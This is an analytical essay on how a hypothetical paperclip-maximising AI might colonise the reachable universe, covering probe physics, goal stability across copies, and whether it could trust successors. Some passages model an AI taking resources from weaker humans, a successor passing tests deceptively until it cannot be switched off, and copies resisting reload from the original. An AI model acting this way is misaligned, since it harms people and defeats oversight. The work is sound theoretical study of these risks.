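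The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, sunlight there delivers about 9 GW to a square kilometre, and a third of this is usable. A tenth of the usable power can throw about 33 kg of rock off the planet each second. Factories in space take five years to turn half of that rock into solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining. Five years of mining at this initial rate provides enough rock for roughly 670 square kilometres of collectors. Dismantling the whole planet takes 31 years, and most of the mass leaves in the last four. Fewer than a hundred galaxies move out of reach during those 31 years.

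A Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the Sun that can use about a third of its output, powers electromagnetic guns that fire the probes, so the probes don't carry fuel for the launch. Each probe delivers a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself and eventually makes a new swarm around another star. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the replicator has a mass of 30 grams. They point out that an acorn can weigh 1 gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine for building a factory that makes acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of a replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980. Nearly all the rest of the probe is a rocket for slowing down on arrival.

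| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket and launch mass | Furthest target (billion light years) | Galaxies in range | Launch energy (joules) | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | fission, 35 t | 4.0 | 116 million | $1.1 \times 10^{29}$ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | fusion, 15 t | 7.6 | 762 million | $1.4 \times 10^{30}$ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
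| 99% | antimatter, 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | $5.3 \times 10^{29}$ | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4,390 years |

The masses and energies in the table are for the 30-gram replicator. Each launch time is how long the swarm would take to supply the energy if it did nothing else. Even the longest launch time is negligible compared with the travel time.

These counts are much lower than Ord's. At half the speed of light, his rule gives an eighth of 20 billion galaxies, or 2.5 billion, while Armstrong and Sandberg give 116 million. They count only bright galaxies, which explains a little of the gap. Most of it arises because their probes coast the whole way, and the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. Ord assumes that the probes keep up their speed, for example by stopping now and then and setting off again. Armstrong and Sandberg prefer direct flights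 because detours take time. For the slower probes, however, the galaxies gained by making short stops would far outnumber those lost to the delay. Stopping would also require more generations of machines between the first probe and the last.

### Sixty-nine doublings

It might seem that filling billions of galaxies would take an enormous workforce, and that a society of AIs would therefore have a great advantage over one. But replicators make their own workforce. Four billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each come to $4 \times 10^{20}$ stars. If a single probe makes one copy of itself, and each of the two then makes another, and so on, the number of probes after $n$ rounds is $2^n$. Since

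$$2^{68} \approx 3.0 \times 10^{20} \quad\text{and}\quad 2^{69} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{20}$$

there is a probe for every star after 69 rounds. Freitas's cautious design takes 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly. At that rate, 69 rounds take 34,500 years. Light alone needs about 30 billion years to get to half of the galaxies that Ord counts as reachable. The number of builders is therefore not what holds the project up.

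A society that starts with a million builders can skip the first 20 rounds, which saves 10,000 years. In that time, the number of reachable galaxies falls by about one part in 500,000. By contrast, raising the launch speed from 50% to 99% of the speed of light multiplies the number of galaxies in range by 36. One AI with a single launch site and a fast probe would therefore reach far more galaxies than a million AIs with a slower probe, and almost exactly as many as a million AIs with the same probe.

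In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, one site launches probes directly at every galaxy. Each probe that arrives then builds a swarm and launches more probes at every star in its galaxy. This takes two or three generations, compared with 69 if the probes multiplied by doubling.

Some paperclip maximisers might not try to reach distant galaxies, because they value later paperclips less. The one in *Defect or Cooperate* values a paperclip that exists this year 1.000001 times as much as one that exists next year. Over a billion years, this preference compounds to a factor of about $10^{434}$, so a galaxy that takes that long to reach is worth less to it than a single paperclip now. It would take the Milky Way and perhaps a few neighbouring galaxies, and wouldn't use any resources to reach the rest. Yudkowsky's maximiser counts all seconds equally, so it would set out for every galaxy it could reach.

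### Dust

Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points of their design. They suppose that a probe can survive a collision with the energy of a grenade blast, about 800 kJ. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain of dust weighing $1.5 \times 10^{-12}$ kg hits that hard. For one probe to be likely to arrive, the number launched at each galaxy must be about

$$R = e^{dA\rho}$$

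where $d$ is the distance, $A$ is the area that the probe presents to the dust, and $\rho$ is the number of dangerous grains in a unit of volume. With an area of 1 cm², they get about 31 probes for the furthest galaxies, and launch 40 to be safe.

This number is very sensitive to the amount of dust, which is in the exponent. With ten times as much dust, each of the furthest galaxies would require $31^{10}$ probes, or nearly $10^{15}$, instead of 31. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that it would then be hard to get beyond the Local Group. By their own formula, this is too pessimistic, because the exponent also depends on distance. Even with ten times the dust, a galaxy a billion light years away would require only about 13 probes.

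The slower probes meet fewer grains that could destroy them, since at half the speed of light a grain has to be about 40 times heavier to do the same damage. But they weigh tonnes, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume they can also fold up to a cross-section of 1 cm². Thirty-five tonnes of uranium with that cross-section would make a rod about 18 km long. A shorter, wider probe would hit many more grains and need a shield.

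Recent work on shields is encouraging but limited. The astronomer Coryn Bailer-Jones, in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026), cites simulations in which about 1 cm of graphite or quartz protects a craft from all but the largest grains on a trip to a nearby star. Nobody has done impact experiments at even 5 to 10% of the speed of light. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) estimates that dust would wear away about 0.5 mm on the way to Proxima, the nearest star to the Sun, a little over 4 light years away. At that rate, 1,000 light years of similar space would remove about 12 cm, which a long, thin probe could withstand. Dust would do more damage to faster probes. Most of a trip to another galaxy runs through much emptier space, and Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching from staging points outside the Milky Way if its dust proves too thick.

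### Brakes

Stopping is harder than starting, because the guns stay at home and the probe has to bring its own brakes. For a rocket that expels its exhaust at speed $v_e$, the ratio of the mass before braking to the mass afterwards is

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \exp\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(v/c)}{v_e/c}\right)$$

where $v$ is the speed to be lost and $c$ is the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg give their fission rocket an exhaust speed of about 4% of the speed of light. The ratio for stopping from half the speed of light is then about a million, so a 30-gram replicator needs a 31-tonne rocket. From 99% of the speed of light, the same kind of rocket would have to be heavier than Jupiter, which is why the fastest probes in the table use antimatter.

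Four per cent is optimistic, since the fission rocket design that Bailer-Jones describes has an exhaust speed of 1.7% of the speed of light. At that exhaust speed, the formula gives about 3 billion tonnes of rocket to stop a 30-gram probe arriving at half the speed of light, even if the engine weighs nothing. The engine in the design weighs 110 tonnes.

But at 10% of the speed of light, the ratio falls to about 365. The rocket could then stop itself, including its engine, with a starting mass of around 40,000 tonnes. Daedalus, a fusion rocket that the British Interplanetary Society designed in the 1970s, would have weighed more than 50,000. The fission engine has so little thrust that it would have to run for thousands of years, but the journey would take tens of millions. By Ord's rule, an AI with such rockets could still spread to about 20 million galaxies, or 0.1% of those reachable in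 principle, if it kept up its speed by rebuilding along the way.

Magnetic sails, which slow a craft by pushing against charged particles in space, may be better brakes, but Armstrong and Sandberg left them out to be conservative. According to Bailer-Jones, these sails would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, so they might stop a heavy rocket but not a 30-gram machine. The other leading proposal, a light sail driven by a powerful laser, weighs only grams but can't brake. On a very long trip, the expansion of space slows a probe without using fuel, although Ord warns that relying on it could halve the distance covered.

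All of this is far beyond existing hardware. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) gives 12% of the speed of light as the theoretical potential of fusion rockets and 20% as the top speed of laser sails in the best-known studies, and neither exists. Bailer-Jones reports that laser fusion experiments have released one ten-thousandth of the energy per fuel pellet that Daedalus called for. The speeds in Armstrong and Sandberg's table are therefore the least reliable part of their case. A superintelligence might do better than human engineers, but it would still be bound by the rocket equation, and the conclusion about numbers doesn't depend on high speeds. A society of AIs would need a way to slow its spacecraft just as much as a single AI would.

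### Copying errors

The scheme depends on machines that can build complete copies of themselves from raw rock, where no one can repair them. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) treats this as feasible and predicts that such probes would fill the Galaxy quickly. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) raises the doubt that copying errors could build up, because machines cut, weigh and weld with limited accuracy. Better software wouldn't remove this problem. A slightly inaccurate lathe makes slightly wrong parts for the next lathe, which passes on those errors and adds its own. Eventually a probe might arrive at its star and be unable to reproduce.

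The loss of precision depends on the number of generations in a line, not on the total number of copies. If each generation lost 1% of its precision, to take an illustrative figure, 97% would remain after three generations but only half after 69 ($0.99^{69} \approx 0.50$). This favours Armstrong and Sandberg's direct shots over a long chain of stops, so an AI with slow probes would have to trade distance against accuracy. It could limit the loss by having each new factory check its tools against something that doesn't wear out, such as the wavelength of a particular colour of light.

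Errors in a probe's program are easier to catch. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) suggests that a simple checksum, a number calculated from the program that changes if any part of the program changes, might keep a mutated probe from ever starting up. Ordinary computers refresh every bit of their memory thousands of times a second with almost no errors. Even if some mutated probes did start up, the probes might still spread. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) models mutants that eat other probes and finds that mutation wouldn't stop the expansion, though it might corrupt the information the probes carry. That corruption would be a serious loss for a paperclip maximiser, because probes that had lost its goal could fill a galaxy without making any paperclips.

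### Neighbours

Other civilisations may have started spreading first. Armstrong and Sandberg reversed their calculation and found that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies, and probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light from 388 million. Nobody has seen such a probe, which could mean that an AI planning to spread may have no rivals nearby. It could equally mean that such probes tend to fail, if many civilisations have tried to send them.

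Some other explanations for why we see no sign of alien civilisations wouldn't apply to a paperclip maximiser. Researchers have suggested that civilisations limit their populations or lose interest in expanding, and *A Less Terrifying Universe?* argues that colonisers would need benefits that outweigh the effort and risks. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) distinguishes a species that gradually settles inviting worlds from machines that expand indifferently. Explanations based on culture and motive apply only to the species, but a limit on how far probes can travel would stop both.

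Rivals could also be on their way without our knowing it. Ord explains that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light is already halfway here by the time the first light from its expansion arrives. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) finds that present evidence is consistent with such civilisations existing out of sight and with there being none. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016), the physicist S. Jay Olson calculated that almost any plausible sighting of one would mean some limit on our own expansion, and that past a certain point faster ships wouldn't help. The 20 billion galaxies are therefore the most that an AI starting from Earth could reach, and rivals may take some of them first.

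Ord's limit depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Measurements fit this model, but he cautions that it is not settled. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no furthest reachable galaxy, and an AI could keep expanding forever. He doubts that the AI would gain as much as this suggests, because most matter may have decayed before the AI reached it, and in a large enough universe the AI would eventually meet other expanding civilisations on every side.

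## Would one agent still be one agent after spreading across space?

The speed of light limits an AI's messages as well as its probes. A question sent from one side of the Milky Way takes about 100,000 years to reach the other, and the answer takes as long to come back. A paperclip maximiser could load every probe with an exact copy of itself, but the copies would have to make nearly all their decisions without asking anyone. It isn't obvious that they would still be one agent after a million years.

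### How big can one mind be?

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, looked at how large a thinking machine can get before its own delays slow it down. He used the ratio

$$S = \frac{\text{length}}{\text{signal speed} \times \text{cycle time}}$$

where the cycle time is how long the machine takes over one elementary step. A human brain is about 0.1 m long, its signals travel at about 100 m/s, and its neurons need about a millisecond per cycle, so $S$ is about 1. In a system with a much higher $S$, the parts must either wait for each other or carry on alone. A mind that worked at human speed, but with signals travelling at the speed of light, could be about 30,000 km across before the delays slowed it down. That is a little over twice the width of the Earth.

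A faster mind has to be smaller. If each step takes a picosecond ($10^{-12}$ seconds), a unit with $S = 1$ is 0.3 mm across. Sandberg sketched two huge computers made of such units. "Zeus" is a diamond-like ball with a radius of 9,000 km, and "Uranos" is a swarm of machines around a Sun-like star, at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The table extends his comparison to longer distances. The last column is for a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, a speed chosen only for illustration.

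| Distance | One-way delay | Picosecond steps during the delay | How long the delay would seem to the fast mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within Zeus | 0.03 seconds | $3 \times 10^{10}$ | 8 hours |
| Within Uranos | 11 minutes | $7 \times 10^{14}$ | 21 years |
| To the nearest star | 4.2 years | $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ | 4.2 million years |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 years | $3 \times 10^{24}$ | 100 billion years |
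| To the Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | $8 \times 10^{25}$ | 2.5 trillion years |

In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculated that a computer slightly smaller than the Earth could keep all its parts in step at no more than about 25 cycles a second. But a larger system can consist of small groups that stay in step internally and exchange results with other groups more slowly. Similarly, low-level systems in the human brain handle most perception and movement, often several hundred milliseconds before we become conscious of it, and we then attribute it to our conscious mind. Sandberg conjectured that a mind with many more layers could grow much larger and still be one mind at the top.

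This could work for Zeus, and perhaps for Uranos. In a galaxy, though, the top layer might decide which spiral arm to convert first, but the lower layers would do everything else. If the top layer sat at the centre of the Milky Way and consulted the whole disc before each decision, one round of questions and answers would take 100,000 years, so it could complete only 10,000 rounds in a billion years. If a conscious thought takes about a third of a second, a person has that many thoughts in less than an hour.

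A probe sent to a distant galaxy may never be able to report home. Light leaving today can still cover 16.5 billion light years, and the outward trip and the reply must together fit within that distance. Even a probe travelling at almost the speed of light can therefore report home only from galaxies that are now within 8.25 billion light years, which make up $(1/2)^3$, or one eighth, of the galaxies in the reachable universe. Probes could fill the other seven eighths, about 17.5 billion galaxies, with paperclips without the home system ever receiving a report. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* explains that probes are still worth sending to such places if the agent's goal counts what happens there.

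### Orders that arrive too late

Suppose a rival fleet is approaching a converted star at half the speed of light. The guards first see the fleet when light that left it one light year away reaches them. By then the fleet has covered half of that distance, and it will arrive in another year. If headquarters is four light years away, sending a question and getting a reply takes eight years, so the orders arrive seven years after the fleet. Trading firms rent space for their computers next to stock exchanges for a similar reason, although the delays they avoid are only microseconds.

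One can turn this into a general argument that central control must fail, and that a maximiser would fill space with many distinct minds:

1. Unforeseen dangers can appear anywhere in the territory.
2. Some of them would do their damage before a distant centre could reply.
3. Paperclips can't defend themselves, and fixed rules deal only with dangers that somebody foresaw.
4. So every region needs an intelligence that can work out what to do and has the authority to do it.
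5. These intelligences see different events, and each does better by specialising in local conditions.
6. So they become different individuals.

The argument is strong as far as the fourth step, provided the dangers are real. In a universe without rivals, most threats would be natural hazards such as meteoroids and exploding stars. The maximiser would have known about these before it left, and fairly simple guards could deal with them. But rivals may be on their way unseen, so it would probably want some real intelligence in each region. It would add guards until another kilogram of them saved no more paperclips than could be made from a kilogram of metal. Nobody can say how much thinking matter that would require, but it should be more than the usual picture of a universe of plain paperclips allows for.

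The last two steps don't show that the copies would want different things. After a million years, a copy beside a flaring red star and another beside a black hole would have different memories, skills and habits. But each might still give up its own existence for a larger total number of paperclips.

### Would it fall apart anyway?

Wolf Tivy thinks that a would-be singleton would break up even if it never left its planet. In *God Hates Singletons* (Palladium, 2023), he starts from the observation that a successful set of values changes the world until its own concepts no longer fit. He thinks liberty in America, for example, has become ambiguous since the 18th century because it succeeded. He then argues that any large agent has to divide up its work, and that sometimes it can compare two plans only by building both. A superintelligence might have to do this to choose between something like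 heavy industry and self-replicating nanotechnology. The branches building each plan would then compete for space and resources, even if they agreed on ultimate values. An outside enemy might force them to cooperate, but an agent that rules everything has none. So the branches would eventually fight, and the war would destroy any values that didn't help to win it.

The branches might avoid this by proving to each other that they will cooperate. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years trying to design agents that could do this, for example by reading each other's source code. Tivy reports that the effort failed. He suspects the obstacle is fundamental, because results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

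Much of Tivy's argument relies on a comparison with human institutions, but copies of a maximiser differ from these most importantly in sharing a final goal. An army and a treasury quarrel partly because soldiers and officials have budgets, careers and families of their own. Suppose one copy of a maximiser runs heavy industry and another runs nanotechnology. Neither gains anything by getting its way if the other's method makes more paperclips. They may disagree about which method does, but they can run a trial, and the copy with the worse method then has every reason to hand over its metal. Tivy would be right about a maximiser that gave its mining branch the final goal of mining, since that branch would defend its mines against the rest. That would be a mistake in designing a new agent, and the maximiser can avoid it by making copies that keep the original's final goal.

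The mathematical argument is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent that can't prove it will keep its goal may keep it anyway. Gödel's theorems rule out certain guarantees, but they don't imply that any particular machine will change its goal. The institute's failure is some evidence that stable designs are hard to find, and Tivy himself calls the theorems only "suggestive". Yet he concludes that the orthogonality thesis is false, because he thinks no mind could stably serve an arbitrary goal. Bostrom claimed only that a given goal can be combined with a given level of intelligence. That could be true even if the mind later changed its goal, though a paperclip maximiser would have to keep its goal for billions of years to tile the universe.

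### Copies that don't need to ask

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that once AI can do everything a person can, it will be technically feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They leave open whether anyone will build one, and they assume it starts with uncontested military and economic power. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfere.

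The easiest part is keeping the goal's description intact. Suppose a stored symbol has a one in a million chance of flipping between checks. If the machine keeps three copies and uses the majority value, it makes an error only when at least two copies flip, which has a chance of about $3 \times 10^{-12}$. With five copies, the chance is about $10^{-17}$. The same method works for calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. This increases the number of operations from $w$ to on the order of $w \log w$, which is manageable even for enormous tasks.

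The checksum that a probe computes from its program before starting up can be more reliable still. If it has 256 bits, there are $2^{256}$ possible values, and a randomly damaged program would match the recorded one by luck with a probability of $2^{-256}$, or about $8.6 \times 10^{-78}$. If every one of $10^{20}$ copies suffers such damage, the expected number that start up with an undetected error is

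$$10^{20} \times 2^{-256} \approx 10^{-57}$$

Even if fresh damage struck every copy once a second for 100 billion years, the expected number of undetected random errors would be about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, so in practice no copy would ever start up with one.

The copies also have to act consistently without talking to each other, which they can do by agreeing on a policy before they leave. For example, if two probes might end up in the same galaxy, both could carry the rule that the one with the lower serial number builds in the centre and the other builds around the edge. Each can then work out from its own program what the other will do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest something similar for colonies that develop different methods during a long separation. When they meet, they could settle the difference with a procedure that both have carried unchanged since before they separated.

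No policy covers every case, so each colony could also carry reference minds, stored copies of the original AI that it starts up only for hard questions. A reference mind hears the case, gives a judgment and is then reset to its original state. It has little chance to drift because all it has learned since launch is what the case requires. To guard against a slanted account of the facts, the colony could start up several reference minds, give them the evidence in different orders and let them compare their conclusions.

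### What a checksum can't catch

Error correction keeps the record of the goal accurate. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it does not protect against changes that come from processing information correctly, and an AI working in an unfamiliar galaxy has to process a great deal of information.

If a maximiser keeps its goal in a separate file, like Yudkowsky's formula for counting paperclips, the file's checksum should stay the same however much the maximiser learns. But human values seem to be spread over many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI's could be too. In that case the AI's checksum would change whenever it learned anything, and a mismatch wouldn't show whether its goal had changed. The maximiser could forbid learning altogether. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, proposes read-only programs so that probes can't deviate from their instructions.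 But he also says that probes need to learn or evolve to cope with unfamiliar star systems, and it's hard to see how one probe could do both. A rival that could learn would also easily defeat guards that couldn't.

A compromise is to let the working copies learn, return them often to a tested state, and have copies that learn less check them. A colony can do all this locally, so distance is no obstacle. Its copies could also vote on important decisions. Suppose each of 101 copies has a 10% chance of having drifted. If they drift independently, the chance that a majority has drifted is about $10^{-24}$. But if the same discovery changes all of them in the same way, all 101 will vote for the wrong answer. Finnveden and colleagues therefore recommend using votes only to guard against drift that is effectively random.

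The figure of $2^{-256}$ applies only to random damage, whereas a rival that captures a factory can replace both the program and the recorded checksum. Arbital suggests encrypting the instructions for replication. With a suitable cipher, any change to the encrypted file makes the decoded version nonsense, so a mutation can't produce a working probe with a slightly different goal. But a rival with a captured factory could still wipe the computers and build its own probes. Identical copies also have identical weaknesses. If a malicious message can take over one copy and make it pass the message on, it can take over the next, and no warning can overtake it because both travel at the speed of light. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about attacks from within the institution's territory, and alien civilisations as the main exception to their argument.

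Honest copies with intact files might still interpret the goal differently, which is Tivy's point about liberty applied to paperclips. Suppose the engineers in one galaxy learn to make a paperclip-shaped loop of wire from 1,000 atoms, far too small to hold paper. An ordinary one-gram steel paperclip contains about $10^{22}$ atoms, so if the tiny loops count, the same metal makes $10^{19}$ times as many paperclips. The reference minds in this galaxy decide that they count. In another galaxy, identical reference minds hear somewhat different evidence and decide that they don't. Each galaxy then has reason to regard the other's metal as almost entirely wasted, though neither has made a copying error.

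A single authority could prevent this, and Finnveden and colleagues would prefer one for complicated goals, because AIs that interpreted the goal separately would probably acquire slightly different values, which could lead to conflict. But they recommend it only as far as the speed of light allows, which isn't far beyond a few neighbouring stars. The maximiser would do better to settle the definition of a paperclip, including its weight and alloy, before launch. This is feasible for paperclips but much harder for a goal like human happiness. A sufficiently cautious institution could also refuse to consider troublesome ideas, or halt philosophy and even technology, but a maximiser that halted technology would give up any undiscovered improvements in making paperclips.

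### Worn tools

Copies can also fail physically. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Axel Kowald, a researcher at Newcastle University's Institute for Ageing, compares probes with living cells. Cells build proteins with ribosomes, which are made largely of protein, so inaccurate ribosomes build even less accurate ones. Below a critical level of accuracy, the faults multiply until the cell can no longer make proteins, which is called an error catastrophe. Above that level, where living cells normally stay, the error rate stabilises.

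Kowald's toy model puts probes below it. Each generation keeps 95% of the previous one's function, and replication slows as function declines, stopping at 10%. The stars are 5 light years apart, and the probes travel at 1% of the speed of light. They take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and they never get beyond 225 light years.

The 5% loss is an assumption, and Kowald concedes that an accurate enough probe is possible in principle. He doubts that anyone would build one, because beings who live for a few thousand years at most would want quick results from nearby stars and would accept lower accuracy to save time. This reasoning might explain why we see no alien probes, but it doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser, which has no natural lifespan. If the maximiser values distant paperclips as much as near ones, it has good reason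 to take the extra time to make its probes accurate.

Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can make replication as faithful as one likes. This only partly answers Kowald, whose errors are in the tools, not the program. Ellery also calculates that if each probe made two more, 24 generations would produce enough probes to fill the Galaxy. Even with Kowald's 5% loss per generation, the last generation would keep $0.95^{24} \approx 0.29$ of the original function, well above the level at which replication stops. But to cross 100,000 light years in 24 generations, the probes would have to average more than 4,000 light years per jump. With jumps of 5 light years, the crossing would take 20,000 generations, and each could lose only about 0.01% of its function.

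*A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) suggests that the limits lie elsewhere, in the ageing of materials during the voyage and in "process-chain closure", the need for the factory to make everything its own production depends on. The writer, a metallurgist, offers this as a practitioner's suspicion and invites correction, ideally with a flowsheet.

Faults like these would leave the maximiser with fewer copies, and perhaps confine it to a small region. They wouldn't give it rivals, because a worn-out factory stops making paperclips without switching to making something else.

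### Nobody in charge

A copy whose goal has changed is more dangerous than a broken one because it can still build. Nobody knows how likely this is. If the chance were one in a billion per copy, $10^{20}$ copies would include about $10^{11}$ with a different goal. If these were thinly scattered, they might be harmless, since nearby copies with the original goal would vastly outnumber them. But if the first probe to reach a galaxy changed before it replicated, and passed on its current mind, the whole galaxy could end up being used for the new goal. The maximiser could reduce this risk by having each colony load new probes from the sealed original instead of from its own mind, although a colony that had already changed would have a reason not to comply.

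No such precaution could restore central control. A maximiser might run a planet, and perhaps the space around one star, as a single mind, but across a galaxy it could send little more than general advice. Most of the galaxies it could reach would never be able to answer. Greater intelligence would not remove the delay, which comes from physics. A copy in a galaxy that will never report home could still want exactly what the original wanted, and the chance of this depends much more on how the maximiser stored and defined the goal than on how far the copy has travelled. So a maximiser that started as a single system would end up as many copies. If they all kept the goal, they would still be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, which allows for a population with shared values, and they could fill the reachable universe with paperclips without central control.

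## Could a paperclip maximiser trust the agents it builds?

Copies that keep the original's goal are no threat to it, but a maximiser that built only copies would never get better at anything. By Ord's cube rule, probes at about 22% of the speed of light could reach 1% of the reachable galaxies, and probes at about 97% could reach 90%. The maximiser could try to invent the faster probes itself, but it might do better to build a more intelligent successor to invent them. It would also want subordinates that are very good at one task, such as smelting ore, and worse than it is at most others, because putting a full copy of its mind in every furnace would waste metal.

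Any of these new agents might end up with a different final goal. A checksum can catch a random copying error, but it doesn't help with a successor, because a successor is supposed to differ from its maker. People who build AI face the same difficulty in getting a system to pursue the goals they intend, which is called the alignment problem. If people find this hard, a paperclip maximiser might too, and it might decide not to build anything more powerful than itself.

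### An economist's jungle

The economist Joshua Gans (2018) turned this thought into a mathematical model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. He borrowed the "jungle" of Piccione and Rubinstein, an economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Taking uses up no resources, and the weak can't form alliances. Humans range in strength from 0 to 1, and those of strength $s$ hold resources $f(s)$. If an AI is stronger than all of them and can always use more resources, it ends up with everything.

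A new AI starts with strength 0, however, so Gans lets it buy more. Strength $y$ costs $c(y)$ and allows the AI to take whatever weaker humans hold, which leaves it with

$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)$$

for making paperclips. If each extra bit of strength brings in more than it costs, all the way up to the strongest human, the AI keeps buying until it can take everything. Suppose the world's resources add up to 1 and everyone has the same amount, so that $f(s) = 1$. If strength costs $y^2/4$, the AI goes all the way, spending a quarter of the world's resources on strength and the rest on paperclips. If strength costs $y^2$, the AI stops at $y = 1/2$. By then it has robbed the weaker half of humanity, and robbing anyone else would cost more than it brought in. The AI also has to pay its way as it grows, so it needs some free way to get its first resources from the weakest people, perhaps by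 persuasion.

Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, and that gaining strength takes an AI that specialises in it. He defends the use of specialists with Charles Babbage's point about the benefits of dividing up mental work.

By Gans's definition, switching on an AI creates a control problem if the AI has different interests from its maker, wants more than its maker and everyone weaker hold together, and becomes stronger than its maker. People have this problem with a paperclip AI, and the paperclip AI has it with a power specialist. The specialist wants only power, so it would put every resource into gaining more, including the paperclip AI's own metal. The paperclip AI would lose the paperclips it could otherwise have, so it never switches the specialist on. It switches on research specialists instead, because they have no strength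 and it can withhold resources from them. A research specialist wouldn't build a power specialist either, since the power specialist would take its resources. The paperclip AI therefore has to trade for its metal, and Gans concludes that its existence can't make people worse off.

This restraint depends on the specialist having a different final goal from its maker, which dividing up the work doesn't require. If the specialist also wanted paperclips, the two would have the same interests, and by Gans's own definition there would be no control problem.

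Gans considers a specialist whose goal is to hand resources to the paperclip AI. Once it had finished, it should switch itself off. But it couldn't be certain that its maker would never need it again, and it couldn't switch itself back on, so it might stay on and gather more power just in case. This is like the endless recounting of a million paperclips, and almost any competing consideration would stop it. A specialist that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have a reason to switch off, because the metal it used to keep running could have become paperclips.

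Gans says he can't settle whether an AI could improve itself while staying committed to its original goal. If it could, the AI again takes everything in his model. The outcome there therefore depends on whether a maximiser can pass its goal on to something more capable than itself.

### The bender and the caster

Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a paperclip maximiser usually couldn't trust the agents it builds, at least with present methods. He calls Gans's assumptions highly debatable and tries to do without them by looking at how training shapes goals.

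Suppose training rewards an AI for every paperclip it makes. It makes them by bending wire, and comes to care about bending for its own sake, much as people care about food and sex more than about the number of their descendants. Nobody notices, because more bending means more paperclips. Now suppose that a cleverer successor, trained with the same reward, would discover that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, and would come to care about casting instead. The successor would earn more reward, but it would cast all the metal and bend none of it, so the first AI has good reason not to build it.

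The bender also can't easily write its love of bending into the successor. Anyone can copy the reward formula, but the learned goal is somewhere among billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. An exact copy would inherit the goal even if nobody understood it. But if the goal is "metal that I bend", the copy becomes a rival, and Salib expects most learned goals to refer to the AI itself in this way. Training has to reward an AI for what it does, because a reward for paperclips made by anyone in the world would teach it very little. Faster hardware is a safer upgrade, but it might require building a chip factory, which people could notice. Salib adds that a mind running much faster might acquire new priorities.

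Whether an AI holds back also depends on what it learns first. If it can improve itself before it can see the danger, it will keep improving itself until it sees the danger. If it can align a successor before it can build one, it has no reason to stop. Salib thinks AIs will most likely see the danger first, then learn to improve themselves, and only then solve alignment. Most people can follow the argument that powerful AI is dangerous, a few can build better AI, and nobody has yet solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will plateau at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

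His evidence from AI systems is limited and old. GPT-4 could explain the danger when he asked, and it wasn't very good at machine learning research. But a model that can explain the danger won't necessarily act on it, and one that helps build its successor because a developer asked it to may have no goal to protect.

The argument applies less well to a paperclip maximiser as Yudkowsky defined it, which knows the formula for its goal and counts paperclips whoever makes them. The maximiser can give its successor the formula, but it still has to make sure that the successor uses it to choose its actions, which the bender never did with its reward.

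### Advantages over human developers

Unlike people, a maximiser could run thousands of copies of itself as researchers, and they would share its goal from the start. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay about people using AI to align AI, imagines 10,000 emulations of the best researchers running at ten times human speed, which would do 100,000 years of research every year. The same essay notes that these researchers would have a harder task than people do, because people have to align a system not much cleverer than themselves, while human-level AIs would have to align a superintelligence.

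A simple goal should help as well, because it's easier to test whether a machine values paperclips than whether it values human flourishing. But a successor with some other goal could make paperclips throughout the tests and stop once nobody could switch it off. To rule this out, the maximiser's researchers would have to learn how to read a successor's goal from its internal workings.

The maximiser could also edit itself gradually instead of building a successor. Replying to readers on the AI Alignment Forum, Salib answered that an AI whose goal had changed along the way wouldn't want to change it back. Stopping just before the change might work, but he doubts that an AI could tell when to stop unless it could monitor the relevant parts of its own network. Small steps aren't automatically safer, either. If each of a thousand edits has a 0.1% chance of changing the goal, the goal survives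 them all with a probability of

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Dividing one big change into a thousand small ones reduces the total risk only if each small change carries less than about a thousandth of the original risk. That seems likely if the maximiser keeps a copy of itself from before the changes to inspect each one, although the copy will understand less and less of what it sees.

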